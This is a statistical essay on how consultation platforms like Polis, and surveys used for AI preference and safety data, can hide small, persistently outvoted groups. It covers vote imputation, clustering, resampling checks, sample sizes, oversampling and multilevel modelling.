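Detection is still possible because each person has 34 votes from which to calculate a loss rate. The bloc's 60 members would form 1,770 pairs, with about 7,400 shared answers in total. An analyst who already knew who the members were could easily confirm that they voted alike, but finding them among a thousand people is much harder.

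One solution is to give everyone a common core of statements. If all participants answered the same 20 statements and then 14 random ones from the remaining 255, two people would share about 21 answers instead of four, with no extra work. Polis already lets organisers show seed statements first. It also lets them ask about participants with statements such as "I currently own a cat", which gives analysts some personal details even when participants are anonymous. But organisers choose the core, so they would have to include statements on which they expect minorities to lose.

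### Filling gaps with the average vote

Before Polis can draw its map of opinion, it has to fill in the missing votes. Small and colleagues explain that it replaces each one with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. In the invented matrix from earlier, Ben didn't vote on rule 4. Four people agreed with it and two disagreed, so Polis would give Ben a vote of 0.33.

Filling in missing votes with a statement's average vote works much better for the majority than for a minority. Suppose a bloc makes up 10% of participants, and 90% of its members disagree with a rule that 90% of everyone else supports. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, the average vote is 0.64, so everyone who missed the statement gets 0.64. That is close to the majority's average of 0.8 but far from the bloc's −0.8.

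The more votes are missing, the more alike the two sides look. If everyone voted on every statement, their average votes would be 1.6 apart. If only 12% of each side voted, as in a consultation with 275 statements and 34 votes per person, the gap would shrink to 0.2.

To draw the map, Polis then subtracts each statement's average from every entry in its column, which turns each filled gap into a zero. The row for someone who answered only a few statements is therefore mostly zeros, so they land near the centre however extreme their views are. On average, a person who voted on a random 34 of 275 statements would be 12% as far from the centre as someone with the same views who voted on all of them.

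Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Here that is √(275 ÷ 34), or about 2.8, which moves the person out to about 35% of the full distance. Small and colleagues describe the correction as somewhat ad hoc. It assumes that people vote on a typical selection of statements, but routing tends to show them divisive ones first, so the correction can also push people out too far.

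They also reported a bug that counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them. In a consultation that accepted 275 of 1,127 submitted statements, the bug would cut the correction from 2.8 to about 1.1, leaving it with almost no effect. They planned to fix the bug in a later release.

Polis generally leaves people who cast fewer than seven votes out of this analysis, to stop them from piling up in the middle of the map. In Gelauff's data, at least a quarter of participants cast six or fewer votes in their first visit. If members of a losing bloc tend to give up early, this rule will remove a larger share of them than of the majority.

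An analyst should never count these filled values as votes. Each one is the average vote on that statement, which is always on the winning side when the majority decides, so every filled gap would count as a win. Someone who lost 17 of their 34 real votes has a loss rate of 50%. If an analyst rounded the filled values to agree or disagree and counted all 275 statements, that person's loss rate would be 6%.

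### Predicting the missing votes

Other systems try to predict how each person would have voted. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, predicts a user's rating of a note. It adds a constant, a number for the user, a number for the note, and the product of a second user number and a second note number. The product raises the predicted rating if its two numbers have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ, so the model can predict that two people will like different notes. The estimates come from the ratings people gave, so there is little data for someone who has rated only a few notes.

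Remesh, another consultation platform, combines a similar method with a language model that processes the text of the statements. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the votes were. If 25% of voters lose on the average statement, a model that always predicts the majority's answer will be right 75% of the time but miss every losing vote.

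Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested whether predicted votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion. Their September 2026 benchmark covers 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from the French platform Make.org. They hid 15% of the votes for the final test, and compared these methods:

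| Method | How it predicts a missing vote |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | From people with similar voting records, or from statements with similar votes |
| Nearest neighbour | From the person's vote on the statement closest in meaning |
| Factorization machine | From numbers it learns for each person and each statement |
| STUMP | In the same way, but starting from the text of the statements |
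| SBGCL | With a neural network trained on the links between people and statements |
| Language model | By reading the person's other votes (on three consultations only) |

They measured accuracy by averaging the success rates for votes in favour and votes against, so always predicting the more common answer gives a model no advantage. They also used two measures directly relevant to losing groups.

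**Consensus distortion** compares each group's predicted approval of a statement with its actual approval among the hidden votes. A statement's score is the largest error for any group, and the overall score is the average across statements. Lequeu and colleagues reported it for the three consultations that recorded traits such as age, gender and politics. The best method, the factorization machine, had an average distortion of 21.7 points. An error of that size could make a rule that 35% of a group supported appear to have majority support, at about 57%.

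That figure may overstate the problem. Two of the three consultations averaged fewer than six votes per statement before the researchers hid any votes. When a group has only one hidden vote on a statement, its distortion must be either 0 or 100 points. The researchers counted only statements they considered eligible, but small vote counts could still have raised the average.

**Community stability** measures whether people stay in the same groups after a model fills the gaps. Lequeu and colleagues took everyone with at least ten votes and grouped them twice, first by their real votes and then using the completed matrix. A score of 100 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance. Collaborative filtering had the best average score, 22.9. The first grouping may also have been unreliable, since it came from a matrix with many gaps, so the low score doesn't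 prove that the second was wrong. But an analyst who finds a losing bloc only after filling the gaps has little reason to trust the list of who belongs to it.

Better accuracy did little to improve either score. Differences in accuracy accounted for about 14% of the variation in stability and 13% of the variation in distortion between political groups. SBGCL was the most accurate method overall but ranked fifth on stability and sixth on distortion. Lequeu and colleagues considered STUMP-based methods the best compromise but concluded no method was good enough for democratic use.

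Giving the models more of each participant's votes improved accuracy and reduced distortion, but stability stayed close to zero in the three consultations the researchers tested.

Polis fills gaps with the average vote. Lequeu and colleagues don't list this method among those they tested, so it has no comparable score. It would do badly in the earlier example of a bloc that makes up 10% of participants. Using the average amounts to estimating that 82% of the people who missed the statement would have approved of it, which is 8 points too low for the majority and 72 points too high for the bloc.

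## How clustering sorts voters into opinion groups

After filling the gaps in the vote matrix, Polis uses an algorithm to sort participants who voted alike into opinion groups. Gelauff notes that facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely lead with the number of groups when they describe a consultation. They may therefore never mention a losing bloc that has no group of its own.

Small and colleagues describe the procedure, which Polis repeats as new votes arrive:

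1. Drop participants who cast fewer than seven votes.
2. Reduce the vote matrix to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis.
3. Divide the people on the map into two, three, four and five groups by k-means clustering.
4. Choose between these versions by their silhouette scores.

As exceptions to the first step, Polis keeps people who had at some point answered every statement then available, and it relaxes the rule for very small consultations. *Minimum Voting Threshold*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, calls seven a "magic number" and adds that the threshold is sometimes stricter.

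### A worked example

Principal component analysis treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Polis keeps only the first two directions.

This example uses the invented matrix from earlier, with seven people and six rules, and ignores the seven-vote rule and the correction for missing votes. The first direction has weights of 0.53, −0.48, −0.47 and 0.50 on rules 1 to 4, and almost zero on the other two. It accounts for 62% of the variation in the votes. The second direction depends mostly on rules 5, 6 and 3 and accounts for another 27%. To find someone's position along a direction, Polis subtracts each rule's average from their vote, multiplies by the rule's weight and adds up the results.

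| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.33 | −0.87 |
| Ben | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| Chloe | 1.34 | −0.65 |
| Dev | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Eli | 0.59 | 2.49 |
| Fay | −2.64 | −0.32 |
| Gus | −2.61 | −0.09 |

K-means then divides these points into K groups. It starts with K centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. With two groups, Fay and Gus form one and the remaining five people form the other. With three, Eli gets a group to himself.

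The silhouette score compares how close people are to their own group and to the next nearest one. If *a* is a person's average distance from the other members of their group and *b* is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group, their score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

A score near 1 means the person fits their group well, and a negative score means they are closer to another group. With two groups, Fay scores 0.94. Eli's average distance is 3.07 to his own group and 4.20 to Fay and Gus, so he scores only 0.27.

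The average score across all seven people is 0.672 with two groups and 0.668 with three, partly because anyone alone in a group scores 0 by convention. Polis would choose two groups by this margin of 0.004 and put Eli, who has the worst record in the matrix when repeated questions count once, with the people who usually win.

Real consultations lose far more information at the mapping step. Small and colleagues report figures from a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber, where 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after filtering. The first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation. The second captured 6.2%, so the map left out nearly 72%. Some of that was presumably noise, but it also included any disagreement unrelated to the first two directions.

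Grossi points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data and questions whether a democratic process should aim to keep the directions with the most variation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that k-means is "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find" compared with newer methods. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, and says there is no single right way to find opinion groups.

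### A split where there is none

Polis never tests whether participants form a single group. A silhouette score can't test for this, because calculating *b* requires a second group.

Suppose participants' views are spaced evenly along a line. With K set to 2, k-means cuts the line in the middle. The average silhouette score is 0.63, nearly as high as in the example above, even though people just either side of the cut have almost identical views. Three groups would score 0.59, four 0.57 and five 0.56, so Polis would report two groups.

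A high silhouette score is therefore weak evidence that groups exist. If the dividing line is off-center, the smaller side will usually lose more votes and may look like a losing bloc.

### A small group that disappears

The opposite error, merging a real bloc into a larger group, can happen at either the mapping or the grouping step.

If a share *p* of participants disagree with a statement and everyone else agrees, the votes on it have a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a 5% minority. In the mapping step, a statement that isolates a 5% minority therefore counts about a fifth as much as one that splits participants in half.

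Suppose everyone answers 29 statements. Four of them split participants evenly along one line, and another four split them evenly along a second, unrelated line. On the remaining 21, the same 5% of people disagree with everyone else, so this minority loses at least 21 of the 29 votes. Each even split has a total variance of 4, while the minority's 21 statements have a total variance of 3.99, so the even splits take up both dimensions of the map. Members of the minority sit in the same places as the people who agree with them on the first eight statements, and no method of grouping the points could separate the minority from those people.

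Even if a minority stands apart on the map, k-means may divide people some other way. The algorithm is designed to minimize the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, and a small group adds little to that total. Suppose the majority forms an even spectrum and the minority forms an identical spectrum off to one side. K-means with two groups can separate the minority or cut across both spectrums. If the minority is 5% of participants, separating it gives a lower total only when the gap between the spectrums is more than 1.15 times their length. If the two camps were equal in size, the gap would only need to be more than half their length.

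Allowing more clusters helps, but Polis creates at most five and applies the same limit when it divides them into subgroups. If voters include five larger groups, a smaller sixth group has to share a cluster with another.

In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used k-means to divide opinion survey respondents, always into two groups. They measured how equal the groups were in size, on a scale where 1 means a 50–50 split. The average across 247 survey samples from 105 countries was 0.88, about the score for a 70–30 split. A 95–5 split would score 0.29. So k-means finds groups of unequal size, but in these surveys the smaller group was usually much larger than 5%. The surveys don't show whether k-means missed smaller minorities, since nobody knows how many existed.

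In the same study, Young and colleagues compared clustering in two dimensions, in three dimensions and without dimension reduction. The polarization scores from the three versions were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.995), which suggests that a two-dimensional map is enough to describe the main divide in a population. The comparison doesn't show that such a map is enough to find a small group, because the method divided everyone into two groups each time. Young and colleagues point out that k-means cannot leave anybody out.

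### What happened when Gelauff recalculated the groups

Gelauff had the published number of groups for 114 of his Polis consultations. For 112 consultations, he also calculated how many groups Polis would have found if it had clustered the final votes from scratch, using the same range of two to five groups.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Polis | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
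| Recalculated | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 consultations, rising in 33 and falling in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. The extra groups could be minorities that the published results had merged, or they could be arbitrary divisions of a spectrum of opinion. But when organisers told the public that participants fell into two camps, recalculating from the same votes would often have given a different result.

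The 12 consultations that reached five groups may have had more, since the search went no further.

Polis begins each update with the map directions and group centres from the previous one, and it accepts a new number of groups only after that number has scored best four times in a row. This keeps the display stable while people vote. But the final groups also depend on the order in which votes arrived, so two consultations with identical final votes could end up with different groups.

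The exported files contain only the final state, so nobody can retrace the steps that led to it. Gelauff tried to recover the published groups from the exports and couldn't do so meaningfully, although he also ran into several bugs in the code. Chance in the algorithm's starting point is unlikely to be the reason, because when he varied the starting point across 180 consultations, the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases.

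An analyst can still use the published groups, because the exports list each participant's group. But Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. Polis Community's *red dwarf*, an open-source Python library, can load the data for this.

Anyone who does so should leave out rejected statements and questions about the participants themselves, as Polis does, and check how the votes are coded. The Polis database stores agreement as −1 and disagreement as +1, but its exports reverse the signs. An analyst who combined votes from one source with outcomes from the other would count every loss as a win.

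### Other methods and a 5% minority

Several other methods could be used to look for groups in the same votes. The table compares how they would treat a bloc of 50 people among 1,000 participants.

| Method | How it works | What happens to the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class analysis | Assumes hidden classes of people, each with its own chance of agreeing with each statement | It can have its own class if there are enough votes to justify one |
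| Ideal-point model | Places people on a line or in a space so that their positions predict their votes | It sits at one end if it differs along the main line of disagreement; otherwise the model predicts its votes badly |
| Hierarchical clustering | Starts with everyone alone and keeps merging the two most similar groups | It may appear at an early stage, before it merges with a larger group |
| Spectral clustering | Links people who vote alike, then divides the network where the links are weak | It stays separate if it has few links to everyone else |
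| Community detection | Looks for groups that have more links inside them than chance would produce | It may merge with a neighbour if the network is large |
| Clustering with fairness constraints | Adds a condition about how the groups must treat people | This depends on the condition |

**Latent class analysis** can work from only the votes people cast, without filling in missing ones, but choosing the number of classes is difficult. Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion, which favours models that fit the votes well but penalises them for each parameter. In a consultation with 275 statements, each extra class adds 276 parameters, which are its agreement rate for each statement and its size.

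Suppose everyone outside the bloc supports each rule 90% of the time, while the bloc opposes some of the rules 90% of the time and otherwise votes like everyone else. By a rough calculation, if each person answers 34 of the 275 statements, the bloc has to oppose about 40% of the rules before the clustering puts it in a separate class. If everyone answers the same 50 statements, opposing about five rules is enough. Using a short list that everyone completes can therefore improve detection more than using a better algorithm.

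Studies of legislatures show that related methods can find groups that cut across party lines. *A Bayesian Model for Co-clustering Ordinal Data with Informative Missing Entries* (2024) jointly grouped US senators and the measures they voted on. It found two larger clusters and a smaller third one in which nine Republicans voted like five Democrats. The model can also treat a missing vote as informative, which would be useful for Polis data, where the routing makes some votes much more likely to be missing than others. But only 3.37% of the senators' votes were missing, compared with about 88% in a consultation where people answer 34 of 275 statements.

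Choices about whom to include can remove a minority before clustering begins. *Degree-heterogeneous Latent Class Analysis for High-dimensional Discrete Data* (2024) tested clustering on 486 votes in the US Senate. It first excluded senators who belonged to neither main party or had missed more than 10% of the votes, which left 94 of 102. These exclusions make sense for testing whether a method can recover two parties, but an analyst looking for outvoted people would especially want to keep independents and frequent absentees.

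**Ideal-point models** are the standard way to map legislators, and Small and colleagues describe Polis as closely related to one of them, DW-NOMINATE. These models place voters on a map without sorting them into groups, so they don't force a split on a smooth spectrum. An analyst looking for a small bloc should check whose votes the model predicts badly. If it mispredicts 50 people's votes on the same statements and in the same direction, those people may share a disagreement that the map leaves out.

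**Hierarchical clustering** produces a tree of merges, and the resulting groups depend on where the analyst cuts it. *B-Call* (2025) uses this approach to put every legislator into one of two poles, left or right. A 5% minority would disappear at that level, though it might be visible lower in the tree. But the lower levels are unreliable when votes are missing. If each pair among 1,000 people has voted on only four of the same statements, and 25% of voters are in the minority on each statement, about 76,000 pairs will agree on all four by chance, and most of the first merges would join people who agree only by coincidence.

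Spectral clustering can find irregularly shaped groups that k-means would split. A common version, normalised cut, minimises a score that weighs the links it breaks against the size of the groups it creates. If people have about the same number of links each, breaking a link to separate a 5% group adds roughly five times as much to the score as breaking one to split the network in half. The method can still separate a tightly knit minority, but will probably miss a loose one.

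**Community detection** usually compares the number of links inside each group with the number expected by chance. Methods that use modularity, the best-known measure, can merge small communities in large networks, though analysts can adjust a setting to look for smaller ones.

*Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) also links people by how similarly they vote, but repeats the analysis for each policy area. It uses DBSCAN, which finds dense areas separated by sparse ones, and then measures how well the groups on different issues match. This comes closer than the other methods to the definition of a persistently outvoted group, because it tests whether the same people vote together across distinct questions. The study applied it to parliaments, where members typically cast several votes in each policy area. A consultation where each person casts 34 votes across ten subjects would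 yield only three or four votes per person on each subject, which is very little data for finding groups.

Grossi recommends exploring fairness constraints because k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their group. However, the effects of these constraints vary widely. Some require every cluster to contain each demographic group in roughly its overall proportion, which would scatter a religious minority across all the clusters and hide the pattern an analyst is looking for.

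Other constraints are meant to produce proportional representation. Under one such rule, if there are K groups, any set of at least 1/K of participants can object when all of them would be closer to some other centre. With five groups, the set must include at least 20% of participants. A 5% minority could object only if the analyst allowed at least 20 groups.

### Testing whether the groups are real

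With any of these methods, the groups can change if a few people or statements are different. An analyst can test for this by repeating the clustering on altered data.

One way to check the groups is to draw a new sample of 1,000 from the original 1,000 participants, allowing repeats, and cluster it again. After doing this a few hundred times, the analyst can count how often two people who appear in the same sample end up in the same group. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) reports a similar figure for members of Congress, but it uses a statistical model instead of resampling to estimate the probability that each pair belongs together. These pairwise figures are more informative than a single list of names because they show who is firmly in a bloc and who could easily belong elsewhere.

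Resampling the statements is a harder test. A bloc that exists only because of three wordings of one question should disappear when all three are removed. The analyst should therefore leave out all the statements on a subject together, because leaving out random statements would usually keep at least one of the three.

Both checks need a way to compare two groupings. The Rand index is the share of pairs of people that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It works badly for small minorities. Suppose one run identifies a bloc of 50 among 1,000 people, and a second run identifies a completely different 50. The Rand index is still 0.82, because most pairs of people are in the majority both times.

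The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement by chance:

(index − expected index) ÷ (maximum index − expected index)

The score equals 1 when the groupings are identical and averages about 0 when they match no better than chance. It would be −0.05 for the two unrelated blocs and 0.45 if half of the names were the same in both runs.

Even the adjusted Rand index can stay high when a minority group disappears. Suppose the first run finds groups of 500, 450 and 50, and the second run merges the 50 into the 450 and changes nothing else. The index is 0.91, which most analysts would consider very stable. A separate overlap score for each group would reveal the loss. The simplest score compares the group's member lists from the two runs, dividing the number of people on both lists by the number on either list.

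A stable grouping may still be artificial, since k-means might cut a smooth spectrum in the same place every time. To rule this out, the analyst needs to run the whole procedure on simulated votes that contain no groups but have the same missing votes and the same level of support for each statement as the real data. If the real data don't score clearly higher than the simulations, the analyst has no good reason to think the groups are real.

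Simulating votes by shuffling each statement's votes, as in the test for excess losses, makes the test too easy to pass because it removes every correlation between statements. A stricter test uses simulated votes in which opinion varies along a smooth spectrum with no gaps.

In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) tested three measures of polarization on artificial elections with 60 voters and 60 candidates. All three gave a score of 1 to an election with two opposed parties. The table shows the first and third measures.

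| Simulated votes | First measure | Third measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed parties | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two parties, with 60% of votes redrawn at random | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Coin flips | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| A smooth progression with no parties | 0.01 | 0.47 |

On the third measure, the smooth progression scored about twice as high as the two noisy parties. Anyone who compared the smooth progression only with coin flips would have mistaken it for a deep division.

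### Joining the groups to the loss rates

Clustering groups participants by how similarly they voted, not by which rules the organisers adopted, so an opinion group isn't necessarily a losing bloc. A small group may win most of the time because it disagrees with everyone else on only a few statements. A large group can also lose repeatedly. If three groups have 40%, 35% and 25% of participants, the largest loses whenever the other two vote together against it.

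The missing step is to calculate each member's loss rate and compare it with the rate expected for the statements they voted on. In the invented matrix, Fay and Gus each lost 80% of their votes, while the other group lost 14% on average, so Fay and Gus's group is a losing bloc. The 14% average includes Eli, who lost half of his votes, so it's better to publish the spread of loss rates within each group than only the average.

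Using the same votes to find a group and to measure its losses exaggerates those losses. If 1,000 people each cast 34 independent votes with a 25% chance of losing each one, the 50 who lose most often will have an average loss rate of about 40%, purely by chance.

An analyst can avoid this by dividing the statements into two sets so that no subject appears in both, then using the first set to identify the group and the second to measure how often its members lose. On the second set, the 50 unlucky people would go back to losing about 25% of the time, while members of a real losing bloc would keep losing more often than that.

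## How small a group a sample can reveal, and whether it can be followed

All of these tests depend on the sample containing enough members of the group. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. If half of those 50 agree with a rule, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. In Huang and colleagues' exercise, the average person voted on about an eighth of the statements. A group of 50 would then cast only about six votes on each statement, and the margin would be nearly 40 points.

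| Group | Members in a sample of 1,000 | Margin if all of them vote | Votes per statement if each votes on an eighth | Margin on those votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3 points | 125 | 9 points |
| A 5% group | 50 | 14 points | 6 | 39 points |
| A 1% group | 10 | 31 points | 1 | Too few votes |
| People in two unrelated 5% groups | 2 or 3 | Too few people | Usually 0 | Too few votes |

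With a 1% group, about a quarter of the statements would get no votes from any member. Intersections of groups are smaller still. If 5% of people are deaf, 5% belong to a particular religion and the two are unrelated, about one sample in twelve would include no deaf members of that religion. Organisers would need 20,000 participants to expect 50.

Six votes can also make a group look united when it isn't. If a 5% group were evenly split on all 275 statements and cast six votes on each, about 60 statements would have at least five of the six votes on the same side by chance.

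A small group's loss rate can be estimated more precisely than its views on any single rule, because the loss rate combines all of each member's votes. Suppose each member casts 34 votes, and members' underlying loss rates typically differ from the group's average by 15 points. The margin of error on the group's average is then about 5 points with 50 members and 11 points with ten. A sample of 1,000 can therefore show that a known 5% group loses unusually often, but it shows only roughly which rules the group opposed.

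### What quotas leave out

Organisers often use quotas to make their sample match the population on age, gender, income and region. These quotas don't guarantee enough members of any other group. If a religious minority makes up 5% of the population and its members are half as likely as everyone else to join, a sample of 1,000 would have about 26 of them instead of 50. The sample could still meet every quota, because other people of the same age, gender, income and region would take their places. The same can happen to an ethnic minority, to people who can't read the language of the questionnaire, and to blind people whose screen readers don't work with the voting page.

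Organisers also can't set a quota for a trait that their recruitment company doesn't track, which is why Huang and colleagues had no quota for race.

Data on AI preferences and safety have similar gaps. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their country of birth, residence or nationality. Only eight qualified, and none had raters balanced on culture, age, gender and ethnicity together. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, which it describes as more representative than many in the field. But everyone in PRISM is an English-speaking crowdworker, and the sample covers only one African country and two South American ones.

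### Who stays out

Researchers draw a random sample from a list of names or addresses that covers nearly everyone, so they know whom they invited and can calculate how many refused. But people who enjoy politics are more likely to accept. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that panels recruited this way still need to correct for having too many politically and civically engaged people.

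Commercial panels are often opt-in: people sign themselves up, usually for small rewards. Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels on 25 measures that have reliable official figures for each subgroup. The opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points for white adults, 7.2 for Black adults and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. On the random panels, even the worst-measured groups had average errors of only 3.6 to 3.8 points. Dutwin (2025) also warns that opt-in samples often match national benchmarks but are less stable for subgroups, although he runs a competing panel, AmeriSpeak.

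Some people who claim to belong to a minority in opt-in samples may not belong to it. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that people who rush through surveys for the rewards disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers want more of those respondents. In one opt-in survey, Pew found that 24% of people who said they were Hispanic also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of everyone else.

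A few false claims of membership can distort a small group's measured opinion. In a sample of 1,000 people, a 5% minority has 50 members. If 2% of the other 950 claim to belong to it, they add 19 false members. Suppose 20% of the real members support a rule, and the false members agree with everything to finish quickly. The group's apparent support would be 42%, more than double the real figure. Reweighting can't fix this, because it relies on people describing themselves truthfully.

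Open links, which many Polis consultations use, miss anyone outside the networks where people share them. Nobody knows how many people saw the link, so organisers can't calculate a response rate. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) points out that bias from self-selection doesn't shrink as a sample grows. The biggest consultation in Gelauff's data, for example, had 33,547 participants, but it asked early supporters of a German left-wing movement what the movement should stand for.

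People who have lost every earlier vote may also decline to spend half an hour on another one they expect to lose. The sample would then include too few of the people the analyst is looking for, and those who did take part would make their group look more content than it is. Pew Research Center's finding about engaged people is consistent with this but doesn't test it, since many people ignore surveys because they are busy or uninterested.

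### Recruiting more people from small groups

Organisers can oversample a small group, recruiting more members than its share of the population would produce, and then give each member's answers less weight in the overall totals. Suppose they can afford 1,000 participants and recruit 300 of them from a 5% minority. Each minority member gets a weight of 0.17 and everyone else gets 1.36. The margin of error for the minority falls from 14 points to under 6, while the margin for the whole population rises only from 3.1 to 3.5.

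The organisers must also use these weights when they decide which rules win. Otherwise the minority would have 30% of the votes and would lose less often only because of how the organisers recruited. But an analyst might do better to cluster without the weights, because k-means is more likely to find a group that makes up 30% of participants than one that makes up 5%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) shows how difficult oversampling can be even for a well-resourced team. In late 2024, the institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed UK residents about eight uses of AI. They invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part. They oversampled Black and Asian people, and people with low incomes or few digital skills. Interviewers phoned 222 people who didn't use the internet or preferred to talk, 65%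 of whom had few digital skills, so an online-only survey would probably have missed many of them.

The team wanted at least 380 people from each ethnic group, enough for a margin of error of about 5 points. They got 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents. The panel had 353 Black members, so the survey would have missed its target even if all of them had answered. The team had already considered nine survey companies and chosen the one best able to reach minorities.

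In the weighted results, 39% of the public, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of facial recognition. The margin of error for Black people is about 7 points before allowing for weighting, so they were clearly more concerned than the public as a whole, but the survey only just shows that a majority of them were concerned. It doesn't show this for Asian people. The categories were also broad. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese heritage all counted as Asian, and that it had too few of each to report separately.

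The institute asked everyone the same questions to keep the groups as large as possible, so this survey covered fewer uses of AI than the previous one. Polis organisers face the same trade-off, because a long list of statements leaves the vote matrix nearly empty.

Studying groups defined by several traits at once takes far more people. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. They combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories into 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After they removed unreliable raters, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 images, so each image got roughly one rating from each group.

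Pooling ratings across many images revealed differences that broader categories had partly hidden. Rastogi and colleagues measured how much more the members of a group agreed with each other than with everyone else, where 1 means no difference. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, but Black millennials scored 1.30 and the youngest Black adults scored about 1.4. However, one rating from a group is almost no evidence of how that group sees any particular image. Getting 50 ratings from every group for every image would have taken 30,000 people and, at the $22.50 each rater was paid, about $675,000. The groups would still not have accounted for religion or disability.

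Oversampling also can't correct for which members of a group stay away. Suppose half of a minority opposes a set of AI rules, and those opponents are half as likely to take part as the rest because they expect to lose. Opponents would make up only a third of the minority's respondents, and weighting the minority back to its true share of the population wouldn't change that.

### Models that borrow from other groups

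Multilevel models offer a cheaper way to estimate what a small group thinks. They combine the group's own answers with information from everyone else, relying more on everyone else when the group is small. In the simplest version,

estimate = *w* × group's rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate

where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *v*), *n* is the number of votes from the group, and *v* is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them.

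Pulling a small group's estimate toward overall support makes it more stable, but can hide a losing bloc. Suppose 80% of participants support a rule, but only one of six votes from a minority is in favour. If groups typically differ by about 15 points, *v* is about 7, and the model would estimate the minority's support at 51%. If eight of 48 votes were in favour, the raw support would still be 17%, but the estimate would be 25%. A better model would draw more on groups with similar views and less on the majority, but the analyst has to know which groups are similar.

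Pollsters often extend this approach into multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. They model how answers vary with traits such as age and education, then predict the answer for every combination of traits. Finally, they average the predictions, weighting each combination by its share of the population in census figures. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that MRP can handle more traits, and more combinations of them, than ordinary weighting.

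But the census may not provide those combinations. It might report that 5% of people are deaf and 5% belong to a certain religion, but not how many are in both groups, which could be anywhere from 0% to 5% of the population. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) proposes calculating the full range of estimates that the separate totals allow. In two examples from earlier research, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

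Ordinary MRP also estimates answers to one question at a time, but finding repeated losses requires knowing how the same people answered different questions. If 20% of a group opposed one adopted rule and 20% opposed another, the share that lost both times could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends the method to estimate answers to several questions jointly and tests it on American survey questions about issues such as abortion and gun control.

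No version of MRP can correct for the fact that people who expect to lose may not take part. MRP assumes that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to take part whatever their answer would be, and *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out that the survey data alone can't be used to test this assumption.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied multilevel models to safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people. It found that some effects of ethnicity depended on gender, and that ratings by Indigenous people varied with their education.

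Saakyan and colleagues fitted such models to their eight datasets. They sorted raters into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, and found that a rater's zone improved predictions in six datasets even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was modest, with zones reducing the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average. Only one dataset showed that the effects of age or gender differed between cultures, and it was the largest and the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone.

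They then divided the world into four broader cultural quadrants and looked for items that exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of items in most datasets met this test, falling to about 3% under a stricter threshold. The looser test requires little evidence. If an item had three raters from each of two quadrants, two "unsafe" ratings from one quadrant and none from the other would be enough.

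One quadrant, made up of countries with more traditional values and more concern for economic and physical security, was often the only one to object. In the largest dataset, it was the only objector on 289 of the 485 items that met the test. But those 289 were only about 6% of the items the researchers could compare, so this doesn't show that people in the quadrant lose on most questions.

### Consulting a small community separately

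For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a separate consultation may be more practical than a bigger general sample. Organisers would need 20,000 randomly chosen participants to expect 200 members, but they might recruit 200 through disability organisations, places of worship or community groups. They might also pay for interpreters and accessible software. Members could also write rules that nobody else would think to propose.

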